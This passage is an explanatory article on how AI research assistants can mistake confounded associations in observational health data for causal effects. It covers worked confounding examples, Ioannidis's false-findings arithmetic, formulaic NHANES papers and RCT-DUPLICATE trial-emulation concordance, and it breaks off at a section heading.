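# How AI research assistants should handle confounded findings from observational data

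## Background: AI research assistants, association and confounding

An AI research assistant is an AI system that analyses data or reads papers and reports what it finds to a person. An assistant that plans and runs the steps itself is called an agent. In medicine and public health, much of the data an assistant works with is observational, such as health records, insurance claims and surveys, which means no researcher assigned people's treatments or exposures. An assistant can easily find in such data that people who took a certain drug or ate a certain food fared better than people who did not. Sometimes the drug or food is the reason, but often the two groups already differed in ways that would have led to different outcomes anyway, which is called confounding. An assistant that overlooks confounding can report that a useless treatment works, even when its code runs correctly and its citations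 are accurate.

### From question to report

Commercial assistants can already take a research question through to a draft paper. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), a scientist can ask a question in plain language, and agents then search databases and papers, run the analysis, and draft figures and a manuscript, while a separate reviewer agent checks citations and calculations. Kosmos, which Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues presented in *Kosmos* (2025), runs cycles of data analysis and literature search for up to 12 hours before it writes a cited report. Some systems work mainly from the literature. Marshall (2026), in *What doctors need to know about AI's rising role in medical research*, mentions the Virtual Biotech, a cluster of up to 37,000 agents that can review published clinical trials.

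Working with health records takes more steps because a hospital database isn't organized as a study. In *ProCARE*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) built an agent that first profiles the tables to find out which fields exist, what they mean clinically, and which dates can anchor a timeline. It then turns the user's question into a formal specification of the patients, exposure, outcome, follow-up period and statistical method. Finally, it writes and runs code, fixes what fails, and drafts a report in which every factual claim must link to a result, a piece of code or a stated assumption.

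An AI research assistant can make mistakes with observational data before it reaches any question about causes. In *VirtualTrialHarness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a Mayo Clinic agent for target trial emulation, an observational analysis that copies the protocol of a stated randomised trial, real or hypothetical. To find out when a patient started a treatment, the agent may have to choose between the order for a drug and the record that a nurse gave it. Li and colleagues point out that a query can use the wrong one and still run without error. Even if the agent gets all of this right, a correct comparison between patients who received a treatment and patients who did not leaves open whether the treatment caused the difference.

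### Hypothesis, association and causal claim

Suppose an assistant finds that patients on a certain drug die less often than other patients. It could report a hypothesis (the drug may lower mortality, and this should be investigated), an association (in these records, patients on the drug died less often than patients off it), or a causal claim (taking the drug lowers a patient's risk of death). A hypothesis only needs to be plausible and worth checking. An association needs correct data and arithmetic. A causal claim needs all of that plus some reason to think that nothing other than the drug explains the difference, and the records alone seldom provide one.

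Some developers build the distinction between association and causation into their systems. The stated goal of the hospital system in *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) is to help people generate hypotheses, so it produces a list of leads for staff to follow up. Fan and colleagues' agent may state associations based on a descriptive analysis, but a rule in the software blocks causal claims unless the study design includes the assumptions and checks they need.

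An association is enough for some purposes. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) divides the scientific uses of data into description, prediction, and counterfactual prediction, which means predicting how things would be if the world had been different. An insurer forecasting deaths can use any association that continues to hold, whatever its cause. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs a counterfactual prediction, and an association that forecasts well can be misleading about the drug's effect.

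Published papers often don't clearly distinguish association from causation. The phrase "risk factor" can mean either a cause of a disease or something merely associated with it, and 59 of the 66 articles examined in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* used it. Medical journals often discourage explicit causal language in observational studies, and most authors comply. But some still discuss their risk factors as targets for intervention, which makes sense only if the factors are causes.

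### What a causal effect is

A causal effect is the difference between what would happen to the same people with an exposure and without it. Y(1) is a person's outcome with the exposure, and Y(0) is their outcome without it. The average causal effect is the average of Y(1) over everyone minus the average of Y(0) over everyone. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, since each person is either exposed or not, so researchers estimate averages over groups.

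A causal claim needs to name both the exposure and the alternative it is compared with, because the effect has no meaning otherwise. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* gives the example of smoking a pack a day, which can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking and can prevent it relative to smoking two packs.

An association is the average outcome among people who took a treatment minus the average among people who did not. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, show how it can differ from the average causal effect, using an invented population of 20 Greek gods and heart transplants. Because the data are invented, both outcomes are known for every god. Ten of the 20 would die if all had transplants, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero, even though six gods would be saved by a transplant and six would be killed by one. In the invented records,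 13 gods had a transplant and 7 of them died (54%), compared with 3 of the 7 who did not have one (43%). Transplants therefore look harmful, as one would expect if the sicker gods were the ones who got them.

Mistaking an association for an effect can reverse a decision. In another of their examples, aspirin halves the risk of death over five years, but doctors give it mostly to people at high risk of dying from heart disease, so aspirin users die 1.5 times as often as non-users. A physician who made this mistake would withhold a drug that saves lives.

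### Why random assignment works

A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, for instance by flipping a coin for each patient. Hernán and Robins explain why this allows causal conclusions with a hypothetical very large trial in which 30% of the treated group and 60% of the placebo group die. If the staff had misread their instructions and treated the other group instead, the death rates would still have been 30% with treatment and 60% with placebo, because the coin made the two groups alike in every respect that matters to the outcome. This property is called exchangeability. It means that the treated group's death rate can be taken as the rate everyone would have had under treatment, and the placebo group's as the rate everyone would have had without it. The ratio of the two rates, 0.5, is therefore a causal effect.

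The coin toss also balances things that nobody recorded or thought of, which no statistical adjustment can guarantee. It balances them only on average, so a small trial can end up by chance with more of the sick patients in one group. Trials also lose track of some patients, and some participants don't take their assigned treatment. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, note that such trials face the same problems as observational studies when estimating anything beyond the effect of being assigned the treatment.

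Studies that follow people over time usually report a hazard ratio. This is the rate at which an event such as death occurs in one group, among those still at risk of it, divided by the rate in the other group. A value of 1 means no difference, and 0.80 means deaths occur at four-fifths of the other group's rate. A ratio doesn't show how large the difference is in absolute terms. If a treatment raises the chance of an illness from one in a million to three in a million, the risk triples but increases by only two in a million.

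Studies usually report a hazard ratio with a 95% confidence interval, such as 0.70 to 0.91. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value, as long as chance was the only source of error. A well-run trial comes close to meeting that condition, but a study of health records may be far from it, and readers can't tell this from the interval alone.

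### Confounding: a useless drug that seems to halve mortality

Confounding is the distortion that arises when an exposure and an outcome move together because they share a cause. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the stock example of ice-cream sales and drownings, which rise together because hot weather increases both.

Suppose a drug has no effect on anyone, but doctors tend to give it to healthy patients. Of the 1,000 people treated, 800 are healthy and 200 are frail. Of the 1,000 people not treated, 200 are healthy and 800 are frail. Over the study period, 5% of healthy people and 20% of frail people die, whether or not they take the drug.

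| | Treated: deaths / people | Untreated: deaths / people |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 40 / 800 (5%) | 10 / 200 (5%) |
| Frail | 40 / 200 (20%) | 160 / 800 (20%) |
| Everyone | 80 / 1,000 (8%) | 170 / 1,000 (17%) |

Among healthy people, 5% die whether or not they take the drug, and among frail people, 20% do. Anyone who looks only at the bottom row, where 8% of treated people die against 17% of untreated people, a risk ratio of 0.47, would conclude that the drug roughly halves mortality. Epidemiologists call comparing treated and untreated people within each group stratifying. Regression and matching are other ways to compare like with like.

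All of them need a record of who was frail. Without one, an assistant has only the bottom row, and nothing in that row shows that anything is wrong. A partial record is probably more common. Suppose the database flags only half of the frail people in each group. The flagged patients die at 20% with or without the drug, which correctly shows no effect. But the unflagged patients are now a mixture. The treated group has 800 healthy and 100 frail patients, with a death rate of 6.7%, and the untreated group has 200 healthy and 400 frail patients, with a death rate of 15%. An analyst who adjusted for recorded frailty by averaging over both strata would get death rates of 10% with the drug and 16.25% without it, a risk ratio of 0.62. The adjustment was correct and it helped, but the drug still appears to prevent more than a third of deaths. The remaining bias is residual confounding, which Igelström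 and colleagues define to include both factors missing from the data and factors that the data capture badly.

Confounding can also reverse a result. In Simpson's paradox, a treatment looks helpful in the pooled data but harmful within every subgroup. Du and colleagues give the example of a treatment that appears to help patients recover until the data are split into young and old patients.

### Errors that resemble confounding

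Several other errors can produce the same kind of misleading table, and they need different remedies.

In reverse causation, the outcome, or an early stage of it, causes the exposure. People with an undiagnosed cancer often lose weight, so weight loss shows up in the records before the cancer does, and low weight can look like a cause of the disease. This association can arise without a third factor, and adjusting for age or income won't remove it.

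Selection bias here means bias from how people get into the data. Suppose asthma and gallstones are unrelated, each affects one person in ten, and a hospital admits everyone who has either and nobody else. Among patients with asthma, one in ten has gallstones. All patients without asthma have gallstones, because otherwise they would not have been admitted. Within the hospital, asthma therefore seems to protect against gallstones. Real hospitals are less extreme, but Igelström and colleagues note that epidemiologists have known for decades about spurious negative associations in samples of hospital patients. Confounding comes from failing to adjust for a common cause, whereas this bias comes from holding fixed a common effect, called a "collider", which in this example is being in hospital. An assistant therefore can't avoid bias by adjusting for every variable in the data, since some may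 be colliders.

Immortal time bias can arise when a study groups patients by a treatment they receive after follow-up begins. For example, a study might follow patients for a year after a heart attack and count as treated anyone who fills a certain prescription during that year. A patient who fills it in month six must have survived until then, while a patient who dies in month two before filling it is counted as untreated. The treated group will therefore seem to live longer even if the drug has no effect.

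Faulty measurement can mislead too, as when the database records a prescription for a drug that the patient never took.

Chance can also produce an association. Du and colleagues gave language models real data on research grants in the Netherlands, where success rates for men and women differed somewhat from field to field, and asked whether the data showed bias in favour of men. Every model they tested answered incorrectly, either attributing the raw differences to gender or invoking Simpson's paradox. A proper analysis, which allowed for the number of fields compared, found no statistical evidence of bias in any of them. Those models are now several generations old, but people make the same mistake.

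### Why more data shrinks only chance error

Chance error shrinks as a study grows because random deviations in opposite directions increasingly cancel out. The other errors are systematic and push the estimate in the same direction in every batch of patients, so adding patients doesn't reduce them.

In the frailty example, with 2,000 people, the unadjusted risk ratio of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.60. With 200,000 people in the same proportions, the ratio is still 0.47 and the interval narrows to about 0.46 to 0.48. The larger sample makes the estimate of the association more precise but brings it no closer to the true effect, which is a risk ratio of 1.

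A large sample can turn a negligible bias into a finding. Suppose one patient in ten dies, a drug does nothing, and slight residual confounding lowers the estimated risk ratio to 0.97. In a study of 20,000 patients, half of them treated, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.89 to 1.05, and most readers would rightly dismiss the result because the interval includes 1. In a database of two million, it would run from about 0.96 to 0.98, and an assistant that judged findings by whether the interval excludes 1 would report a small, precisely measured benefit.

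## How many associations found by searching records are false

An assistant with access to a hospital's records can test thousands of pairs of drugs and outcomes in an afternoon and report the ones that pass a statistical test. The results don't show how many of those associations are real, but *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives a way to estimate the share from four quantities.

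### Ioannidis's argument

Ioannidis uses R for the odds, before anyone looks at the data, that a tested relation is real. R is the number of real relations tested divided by the number of false ones. If researchers test only ideas that already have good support, R might be 1, which means half of them are real. If they search through a thousand candidates for each real one, R is about 1/1,000.

A p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the one in the data if only chance were at work. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant, or positive, when its p-value is below 0.05. The false-positive rate, α, is then 5%, so about five of every 100 tests of non-existent relations come out positive by chance. Power is the probability that a test detects a real relation. Ioannidis writes it as 1 − β, where β is the probability of missing the relation.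 Power increases with study size and effect size.

For every non-existent relation tested there are R real ones. The real ones produce (1 − β)R positive results, on average, and the non-existent one produces α. The probability that a positive finding is true, which Ioannidis calls the positive predictive value or PPV, is therefore:

PPV = (1 − β)R / [(1 − β)R + α]

A positive finding is more likely true than false only if (1 − β)R is larger than α.

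So far, chance is the only source of error. Ioannidis then adds bias, u, which is the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but end up as positive findings anyway, because of flaws in the design, data, analysis or reporting. He assumes that u is the same for real and non-existent relations. Bias then turns a share u of the missed real relations into positive findings, and does the same to a share u of the correct negatives:

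PPV = [(1 − β)R + uβR] / [(1 − β)R + uβR + α + u(1 − α)]

Most of Ioannidis's examples of bias involve selective reporting or changing an analysis after seeing the results. But his definition is broad enough to include confounding, which can distort an honest assistant's findings as badly as a dishonest researcher's.

### Screening 10,000 associations

Suppose an assistant tests 10,000 associations, of which 100 are real, so R is 100/9,900, or about 0.01. With 80% power, it detects 80 of the real ones. With a 5% significance threshold, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 that aren't real. Of its 575 positive findings, 80 are true, or about 14%.

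If u is 0.2, the assistant reports a fifth of the 20 real relations it would otherwise have missed, which brings its true findings to 84. It also reports a fifth of the 9,405 correct negatives as positives, which adds 1,881 false findings to the original 495. Only 84 of its 2,460 findings are then true, or about 3%.

More data would do little to fix this. In the version without bias, raising the power to 100% increases the share of findings that are true from 14% to only 17%, because it adds 20 true findings and removes no false ones. With confounding, more data may lower that share. Ioannidis treats u as fixed, but as databases grow, weaker confounding can produce a positive result, so u rises. If u reached 1, every test would be positive and 1% of the findings would be true, the same as if the assistant had picked pairs at random.

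Ioannidis also considers several teams studying the same questions. Suppose ten teams each test all 10,000 associations on their own data, without bias, and publish every association that any of them finds. Together they detect practically all 100 real relations. But each non-existent relation has a 40% chance of testing positive for at least one team, which produces about 3,970 false findings, so only 2.5% of the published findings are true. An assistant that reruns one analysis with different age groups, dates or definitions until it gets a positive result has a similar problem, though a milder one because its tests overlap.

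Ioannidis points out that readers of a published paper usually can't tell how much searching came before the reported finding. This is easier to fix with an AI agent, because its logs can record every test it ran and its report can include the number.

### Why correcting for multiple tests leaves confounded findings in place

The usual remedy for testing many things at once is a stricter threshold. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so a finding here would need a p-value below 0.000005. If chance were the only source of false positives, their expected number would drop from 495 to about 0.05, although the assistant would also miss more of the real relations. Other methods control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the positive ones, and usually miss fewer real relations.

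These corrections do much less about confounding. Suppose that a fifth of the 9,900 non-existent effects, or 1,980, are confounded, and that the database is large enough for all of them to show up as associations. The other 7,920 produce 396 false positives by chance, for a total of 2,376 false findings, as in the example with u = 0.2. A Bonferroni correction removes practically all of the 396, but the 1,980 remain if the confounding is strong enough to pass the new threshold, as it often is in a large database. Then, even if the correction loses none of the 84 true findings, only 84 of the remaining 2,064 findings are true, or about 4% instead of 3%.

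The multiple-testing correction is working properly. A p-value is used to test whether two things are associated in the population the records come from. Confounded pairs really are associated, so a stricter threshold doesn't single them out.

An assistant that ranks its findings by p-value may even put the most confounded ones at the top. Ioannidis imagines a field where researchers have linked 60 nutrients to a certain tumour, with relative risks of 1.2 to 1.4, though no nutrient affects the risk of that tumour. Those relative risks measure only the field's bias. He concludes that in most fields a very large and highly significant effect may be more likely to indicate bias than a discovery.

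### Why a second database can repeat the error

Repeating an analysis in another database removes most chance findings. Of the 396 in the example, only about ten would come out positive again in the same direction. But confounding can easily recur. Doctors at both hospitals may avoid giving a certain drug to frail patients, and people who take vitamins may smoke less and exercise more in both countries. Replication in a second database therefore helps rule out chance, but to confirm that an association is causal, researchers need a study that doesn't share the same confounding, such as a randomised trial.

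Vitamin E is a good example, described in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005). Two cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, reported in 1993 that people who took more vitamin E had less coronary heart disease. One covered 39,910 men and the other 87,245 women. A trial of 2,002 patients then appeared to confirm the benefit, with a 47% reduction in cardiovascular deaths and non-fatal heart attacks. But a trial of 9,541 people found no benefit, with a relative risk of 1.05 for cardiovascular death and 1.02 for heart attack. Chance may explain the smaller trial's result, but it is a poor explanation for two large cohorts that agreed with each other. Both consisted of American health workers, so they could well have shared the same confounders.

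### Claims that trials later tested

Ioannidis's formulas don't give the values of R and u in practice. Another approach is to count how many observational claims were confirmed when someone ran a trial.

In a 2011 article in the magazine *Significance*, Stanley Young and Alan Karr reported the lowest replication rate of any such count. They collected 12 articles from prominent journals in which randomised trials had tested 52 observational claims. According to the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences, none of the 52 held up in the claimed direction, and five trial results were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Young and Karr concluded that any claim from an observational study is most likely wrong. Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine explains that "wrong" here means the claim will not replicate under rigorous testing.

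Bad luck can't explain this result. If all 52 claims had been true and the trials had 80% power, about 42 would have succeeded. But CEBM describes the count as informal, and Young and Karr started from trials, not from a representative list of observational claims. The 52 claims also weren't independent, because most of the trials tested several treatments, such as vitamin D and calcium separately and together. The count is strong evidence that observational claims can fail in large numbers, but it can't give a failure rate for observational research as a whole.

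In his study of highly cited research, Ioannidis took articles published between 1990 and 2003 that had more than 1,000 citations and had appeared in one of three leading general medical journals or in a high-impact specialty journal. He kept the 49 that reported original data on whether a treatment or preventive measure works, then looked for later studies of comparable or larger size, or with better controls. Of the 45 articles that claimed a benefit, later research contradicted seven, found a weaker or more limited benefit for another seven, and replicated 20. The other 11 remained largely unchallenged.

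Only six of the 45 studies were not randomised trials, and later research contradicted or weakened five of them, compared with nine of the 39 trials. The often-quoted figure of five out of six is imprecise because it rests on so few studies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. Two of the six were reports on 9 and 22 patients, which have little in common with a search through health records.

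The other four were cohort studies, including the two vitamin E studies. The third found 44% less coronary disease among women on hormone therapy, but a large trial later found a 29% increase. The fourth, a study of 805 people, linked plant compounds called flavonoids to a 68% lower risk of coronary disease. Later research found a 20% lower risk, but it pooled more cohort studies, so it replicated a weaker association without establishing a cause. Trials tested the findings of three of these highly cited cohort studies and confirmed none of them, though the three covered only two separate questions, vitamin E and hormone therapy.

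### How far the pessimism is justified

Neither count comes from a random sample of observational claims. Ioannidis acknowledges that researchers retest famous studies more often, and that this may be especially true of those without randomisation. He also cites Poynard and colleagues, who analysed conclusions from liver research published between 1945 and 1999. About 60% were still considered true in 2000, and conclusions from studies with and without randomisation held up equally well.

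These counts omit some of the best observational findings because nobody could ethically test them in a trial. For example, smoking raises the risk of cancer and cardiovascular disease by a factor of 3 to 20, but a trial would have to assign people to smoke. But the counts also omit thousands of minor associations that nobody thought worth a trial, and those may well be less reliable than average. Systematic comparisons, which match observational estimates with trials of the same question, avoid some of this selection.

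Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek estimated a much lower rate of false positive findings, only 14%, in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate and application to the top medical literature* (2014). They used software to extract 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of papers published in five leading medical journals from 2000 to 2010. When no relation exists and only chance is at work, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas real relations produce many very small ones. Jager and Leek fitted a mixture of these two patterns to the p-values below 0.05 to estimate the share of positive findings that were false.

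Ioannidis replied that authors choose which p-values to put in an abstract, and that about half of the papers were randomised trials or systematic reviews, which make up only about 4% of the medical literature. He also objected that the method ignores confounding. For an assistant searching health records, I think this last objection matters most. </br>

A confounded association in a large database has a tiny p-value, so Jager and Leek's method would count it as true. Their 14% is at best an estimate of the share of published associations that are due to chance. The share that are not causal could be much larger.

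A harder objection to answer is that the result depends heavily on R and u, and nobody knows either. The table shows the share of positive findings that are true, assuming 80% power and a 5% significance threshold.

| Share of tested relations that are real | True findings, no bias | True findings, u = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 3% |
| 10% | 64% | 28% |
| 50% | 94% | 78% |

Ioannidis accepts that any choice of R is subjective, but argues that a rough guess still helps put a claim in context, and that experience in neighbouring fields can inform it. The table supports this. With u at 0.2, a positive finding is more likely true than false only if more than 22% of the tested relations are real. That may be realistic for an assistant checking a short list of well-supported ideas, but it is hard to believe for one that tests every drug against every diagnosis. The claim in the title of Ioannidis's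 paper, that most findings are false, is therefore much safer to make about broad searches than about published research in general.

### Mass-produced findings from one survey

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is easy to search for associations because its data are free and ready-made software can download and analyse them. The survey combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and aims to recruit about 10,000 people in each two-year cycle. The latest cycle has over 700 variables, which form about 245,000 pairs. Even if none of the variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance.

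In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) looked for papers that used the NHANES survey to link a single factor to a single health condition. They searched the PubMed and Scopus databases for titles that contained "NHANES", a form of "association" or "correlation", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Screening left 341 papers published between January 2014 and 9 October 2024. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in about the first nine months of 2024. The search was narrow and probably missed many similar papers.

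Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers that each reported a significant association without correcting for the others. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 as one set of tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli false-discovery correction, after which only 13 associations remained significant. They didn't correct the other 313 papers, so this result can't give a precise estimate of how many associations in the whole collection are false.

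The figure of 13 also depends on the choice of correction. Benjamini–Yekutieli is a strict method that allows for tests being related. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg method would have kept all 28 associations, because it keeps every result when all the p-values are below 0.05. But the correction was also too lenient in one way, because it counted only the 28 published associations and not any others that researchers tried and left out. Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't determine how many of those there were.

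A factor that remains associated with depression after the correction doesn't necessarily cause it. The remaining factors include overactive bladder, poor dental health and physical activity. Depressed people may exercise less and neglect their teeth, and poverty or chronic illness could contribute to all of these. NHANES questions and examines each participant in a single cycle, so its data usually can't show whether the depression or the factor came first.

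Suchak and colleagues also found signs that researchers had used data selectively. Of 14 papers on one blood marker of inflammation, ten used only some of the available years. Two of them linked the marker to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. Researchers can have good reasons to leave out some years, but their papers would look the same if they had tried different periods until one gave a positive result.

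The evidence that AI drove this growth is circumstantial. Suchak and colleagues inferred AI's role from the pace of publication, the papers' formulaic structure and how easily the survey data can be analysed automatically. They didn't measure how many authors used AI. The number of papers had already jumped to 33 in 2022, and ChatGPT only came out at the end of November that year. Conventional software and pressure to publish could explain much of the early growth. Language models probably contributed to the later growth, but the study can't show how much.

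### Other open datasets

A follow-up suggests that the problem extends well beyond NHANES. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) counted papers that mentioned any of 36 health and biomedical datasets. They fitted a forecasting model to the yearly counts from 2014 to 2022 and compared its predictions with the actual counts. The 2025 count was above the forecast's 95% interval for nine datasets, including NHANES, the UK Biobank and the US Food and Drug Administration's database of suspected drug side effects. Together, the nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast. Papers on genomics, the comparison group, grew by a factor of only 1.4.

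Titles also became more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US public health database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69% in three years.

Spick and colleagues didn't check the papers' results, so the 11,577 extra papers can't be treated as a count of false findings. They also couldn't tell whether papers came from paper mills, which mass-produce manuscripts for sale, or from individual researchers using language models. Their forecast is based on only nine yearly counts, and some growth has legitimate causes, such as the UK Biobank's release of new data. The growth in drug-safety papers is still worrying because reports to the side-effects database are voluntary, so they can't show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it.

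Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone. Authors must add experiments that test the finding's robustness, or data from their own institutions. *PLOS One*'s rejection rate for such papers rose from 40% to 94%, and Ide and Nakayama worry that rules this strict could shut out useful exploratory work. The requirement should catch many chance findings, but it will do less about confounding if authors can meet it with records from their own hospital, where the same kinds of patients may get the same treatments for the same reasons.

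## How often randomised trials confirm observational estimates

Researchers can judge observational estimates more systematically by pairing each one with a randomised trial of the same question and measuring how well the two agree, which they call concordance. The results range from close agreement to almost none, depending on which studies they pair and what they count as agreement.

### Measuring agreement

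PARADIGM-HF, a trial of a heart-failure treatment, found a hazard ratio of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.87). An observational study that copied its protocol using insurance claims found no benefit, with a hazard ratio of 1.02 (0.91 to 1.14).

Estimate agreement means that the observational estimate falls inside the trial's confidence interval, and 1.02 does not. Significance agreement means that both studies find a significant effect in the same direction, or that neither finds one. The pair fails this test too, because only the trial found a significant effect. The standardised difference, z, compares the gap between the two results with the chance error in both:

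z = (log of trial ratio − log of observational ratio) / √(SE² of trial + SE² of observational study)

SE is the standard error of each log ratio, calculated by dividing the width of its 95% interval on the log scale by 3.92. For PARADIGM-HF, the log ratios are −0.223 and 0.020, and their standard errors are about 0.045 and 0.057. Dividing the difference of −0.243 by the combined standard error of 0.073 gives a z of about −3.3. The published figure, from unrounded results, is −3.42. If two studies estimate the same effect without bias, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, so researchers count any value inside that range as agreement.

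The ratio of ratios is one estimate divided by the other, in this case 1.02/0.80, or about 1.28. A value of 1 means the estimates are equal. Some papers divide by the trial's result and others by the observational one, so a value above 1 can mean opposite things in different papers.

The correlation coefficient describes a whole set of paired results. It is 1 if the pairs lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the results in each pair match. If every observational estimate were double the true effect on the log scale, the correlation between the estimates and the true effects would still be 1.

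Even unbiased studies wouldn't agree every time. If two studies are unbiased and equally precise, the second estimate falls inside the first study's 95% interval only about 83% of the time. If both have 80% power to detect a real effect, both detect it only 64% of the time.

### RCT-DUPLICATE

The PARADIGM-HF comparison comes from RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's results for 32 drug trials. The team chose trials that insurance claims had a fair chance of reproducing. The claims had to record the treatment, comparator, outcome, main entry criteria and key confounders, and include enough patients to match the trial's statistical power.

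Each emulation compared patients starting one drug with similar patients starting another, in up to three US claims databases. The team matched patients on a propensity score, the estimated probability of receiving a treatment given a patient's recorded characteristics, aiming to balance more than 100 of those characteristics between the groups. It publicly registered every protocol after checking feasibility but before comparing outcomes between the drugs, so that it could not try several designs and report the one that best matched the trial.

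Matching changed the estimates substantially. For LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the insurance claims data gave a hazard ratio of 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after, compared with 0.87 in the trial. An assistant that reported the unmatched comparison would have claimed a 43% reduction in risk, when the trial found 13%.

The correlation between the trial and observational estimates was 0.82 across all pairs (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.91). The pairs agreed in 75% of cases by standardised difference and in 66% by estimate agreement. However, removing one or two outlying pairs could move the correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86.

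Wang and Schneeweiss then divided the trials into 16 that the claims could emulate closely and 16 that they could not. A close emulation needed a reasonable comparator and a well-recorded outcome. The trial also had to be free of four features that claims data can't reproduce:

- treatment that started in hospital
- a trial period before randomisation that selected patients who responded to one of the treatments
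- a requirement to stop existing treatment at randomisation
- an effect that took a long time to appear

The correlation was 0.93 in the close group and 0.53 in the other. But the team devised this split after seeing the results, so it may exaggerate how well anyone could have predicted which emulations would match their trials. Some close emulations still disagreed with their trials. ONTARGET, a trial of blood-pressure drugs, found no difference (1.01, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.09), while its emulation found a clear benefit (0.83, 0.77 to 0.90).

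Some pairs that count as agreement would have misled an assistant. CARMELINA, TECOS and SAVOR-TIMI, three trials that compared diabetes drugs with placebo, found hazard ratios of 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00. The emulations found 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81, all statistically significant. Claims databases contain no placebo patients, so the team used people starting a much cheaper class of older drugs and expected confounding from social and economic differences that claims record poorly. All three pairs still passed on significance, because an emulation gets partial credit if it meets the trial's standard for showing a drug is no worse than its comparator, even if it also suggests the drug is better. This suits a regulator checking a drug for harm, but an assistant looking for benefits would have reported three that the trials did not find.

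The team also predicted the results of two trials before they were public. For CAROLINA, which compared two diabetes drugs, the claims data gave a hazard ratio of 0.91 and the trial found 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, which compared two prostate cancer drugs, the figures were 1.35 and 1.28. Both predictions passed every agreement test, and knowing the trial results could not have influenced them. But the tests were fairly easy to pass. Neither trial found a significant difference, and PRONOUNCE's interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any forecast would have agreed with it. Members of the group have since predicted the result of SEPRA, a semaglutide trial that was still under way (Kattinakere Sreedhara, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2025, *Using real-world data to predict findings of an ongoing phase IV trial*).

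### The 2026 review of 106 pairs

In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a separate group, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), examined whether these results hold more widely. They collected 49 studies that set out to emulate a specific trial, which gave them 106 pairs of emulation and trial results. About a quarter of the pairs came from RCT-DUPLICATE, so the two sets of results overlap.

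| | RCT-DUPLICATE, all 32 | Closer 16 | Other 16 | 2026 review, all 106 | Closer 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Agreement by standardised difference | 75% | 88% | 69% | 79% | 87% |
| Estimate agreement | 66% | 88% | 50% | 69% | 79% |
| Full significance agreement | 56% | 75% | 38% | 50% | 58% |

The lower overall correlation probably reflects a wider mix of diseases and data sources. Close emulation still had an advantage, which matters because this time the criteria existed before the review began. However, the reviewers knew which articles they were rating, so the test still wasn't blind.

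The review is less helpful for predicting which emulations will fail. Among individual design features, a delayed treatment effect was most clearly linked to poor agreement. Poorly recorded outcomes, a large difference in the proportion of men and treatment that started in hospital were also linked to poor agreement, but chance could explain those links. After correction for multiple tests, only the overall rating of closeness remained significant. The best combination of features explained about 10% of the variation in agreement.

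Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023) had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials*, an earlier re-analysis of 29 RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. In their model, three features accounted for nearly all the disagreement beyond chance: starting treatment in hospital, stopping existing treatment at randomisation, and delayed effects. But they chose this model from 1,024 candidates using only 29 pairs, so it may have fitted quirks of those trials. In the larger review, stopping existing treatment was not associated with agreement.

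The review also found that emulations based only on insurance claims differed from their trials in a consistent direction, with a ratio of ratios of 0.89 (0.81 to 0.98). A ratio below 1 means the emulation found a lower relative risk of bad outcomes with the treatment than the trial did, so for a drug that works, the emulation exaggerated the benefit. Wang and colleagues describe this as underestimating the treatment effect, which readers could mistake for underestimating the benefit.

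These figures may overstate agreement. Nearly all the emulations were done after the trial they copied, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration. A researcher who already knows the trial's result can keep adjusting an analysis until it matches, or decide not to publish one that doesn't.

### Observational studies that came before the trials

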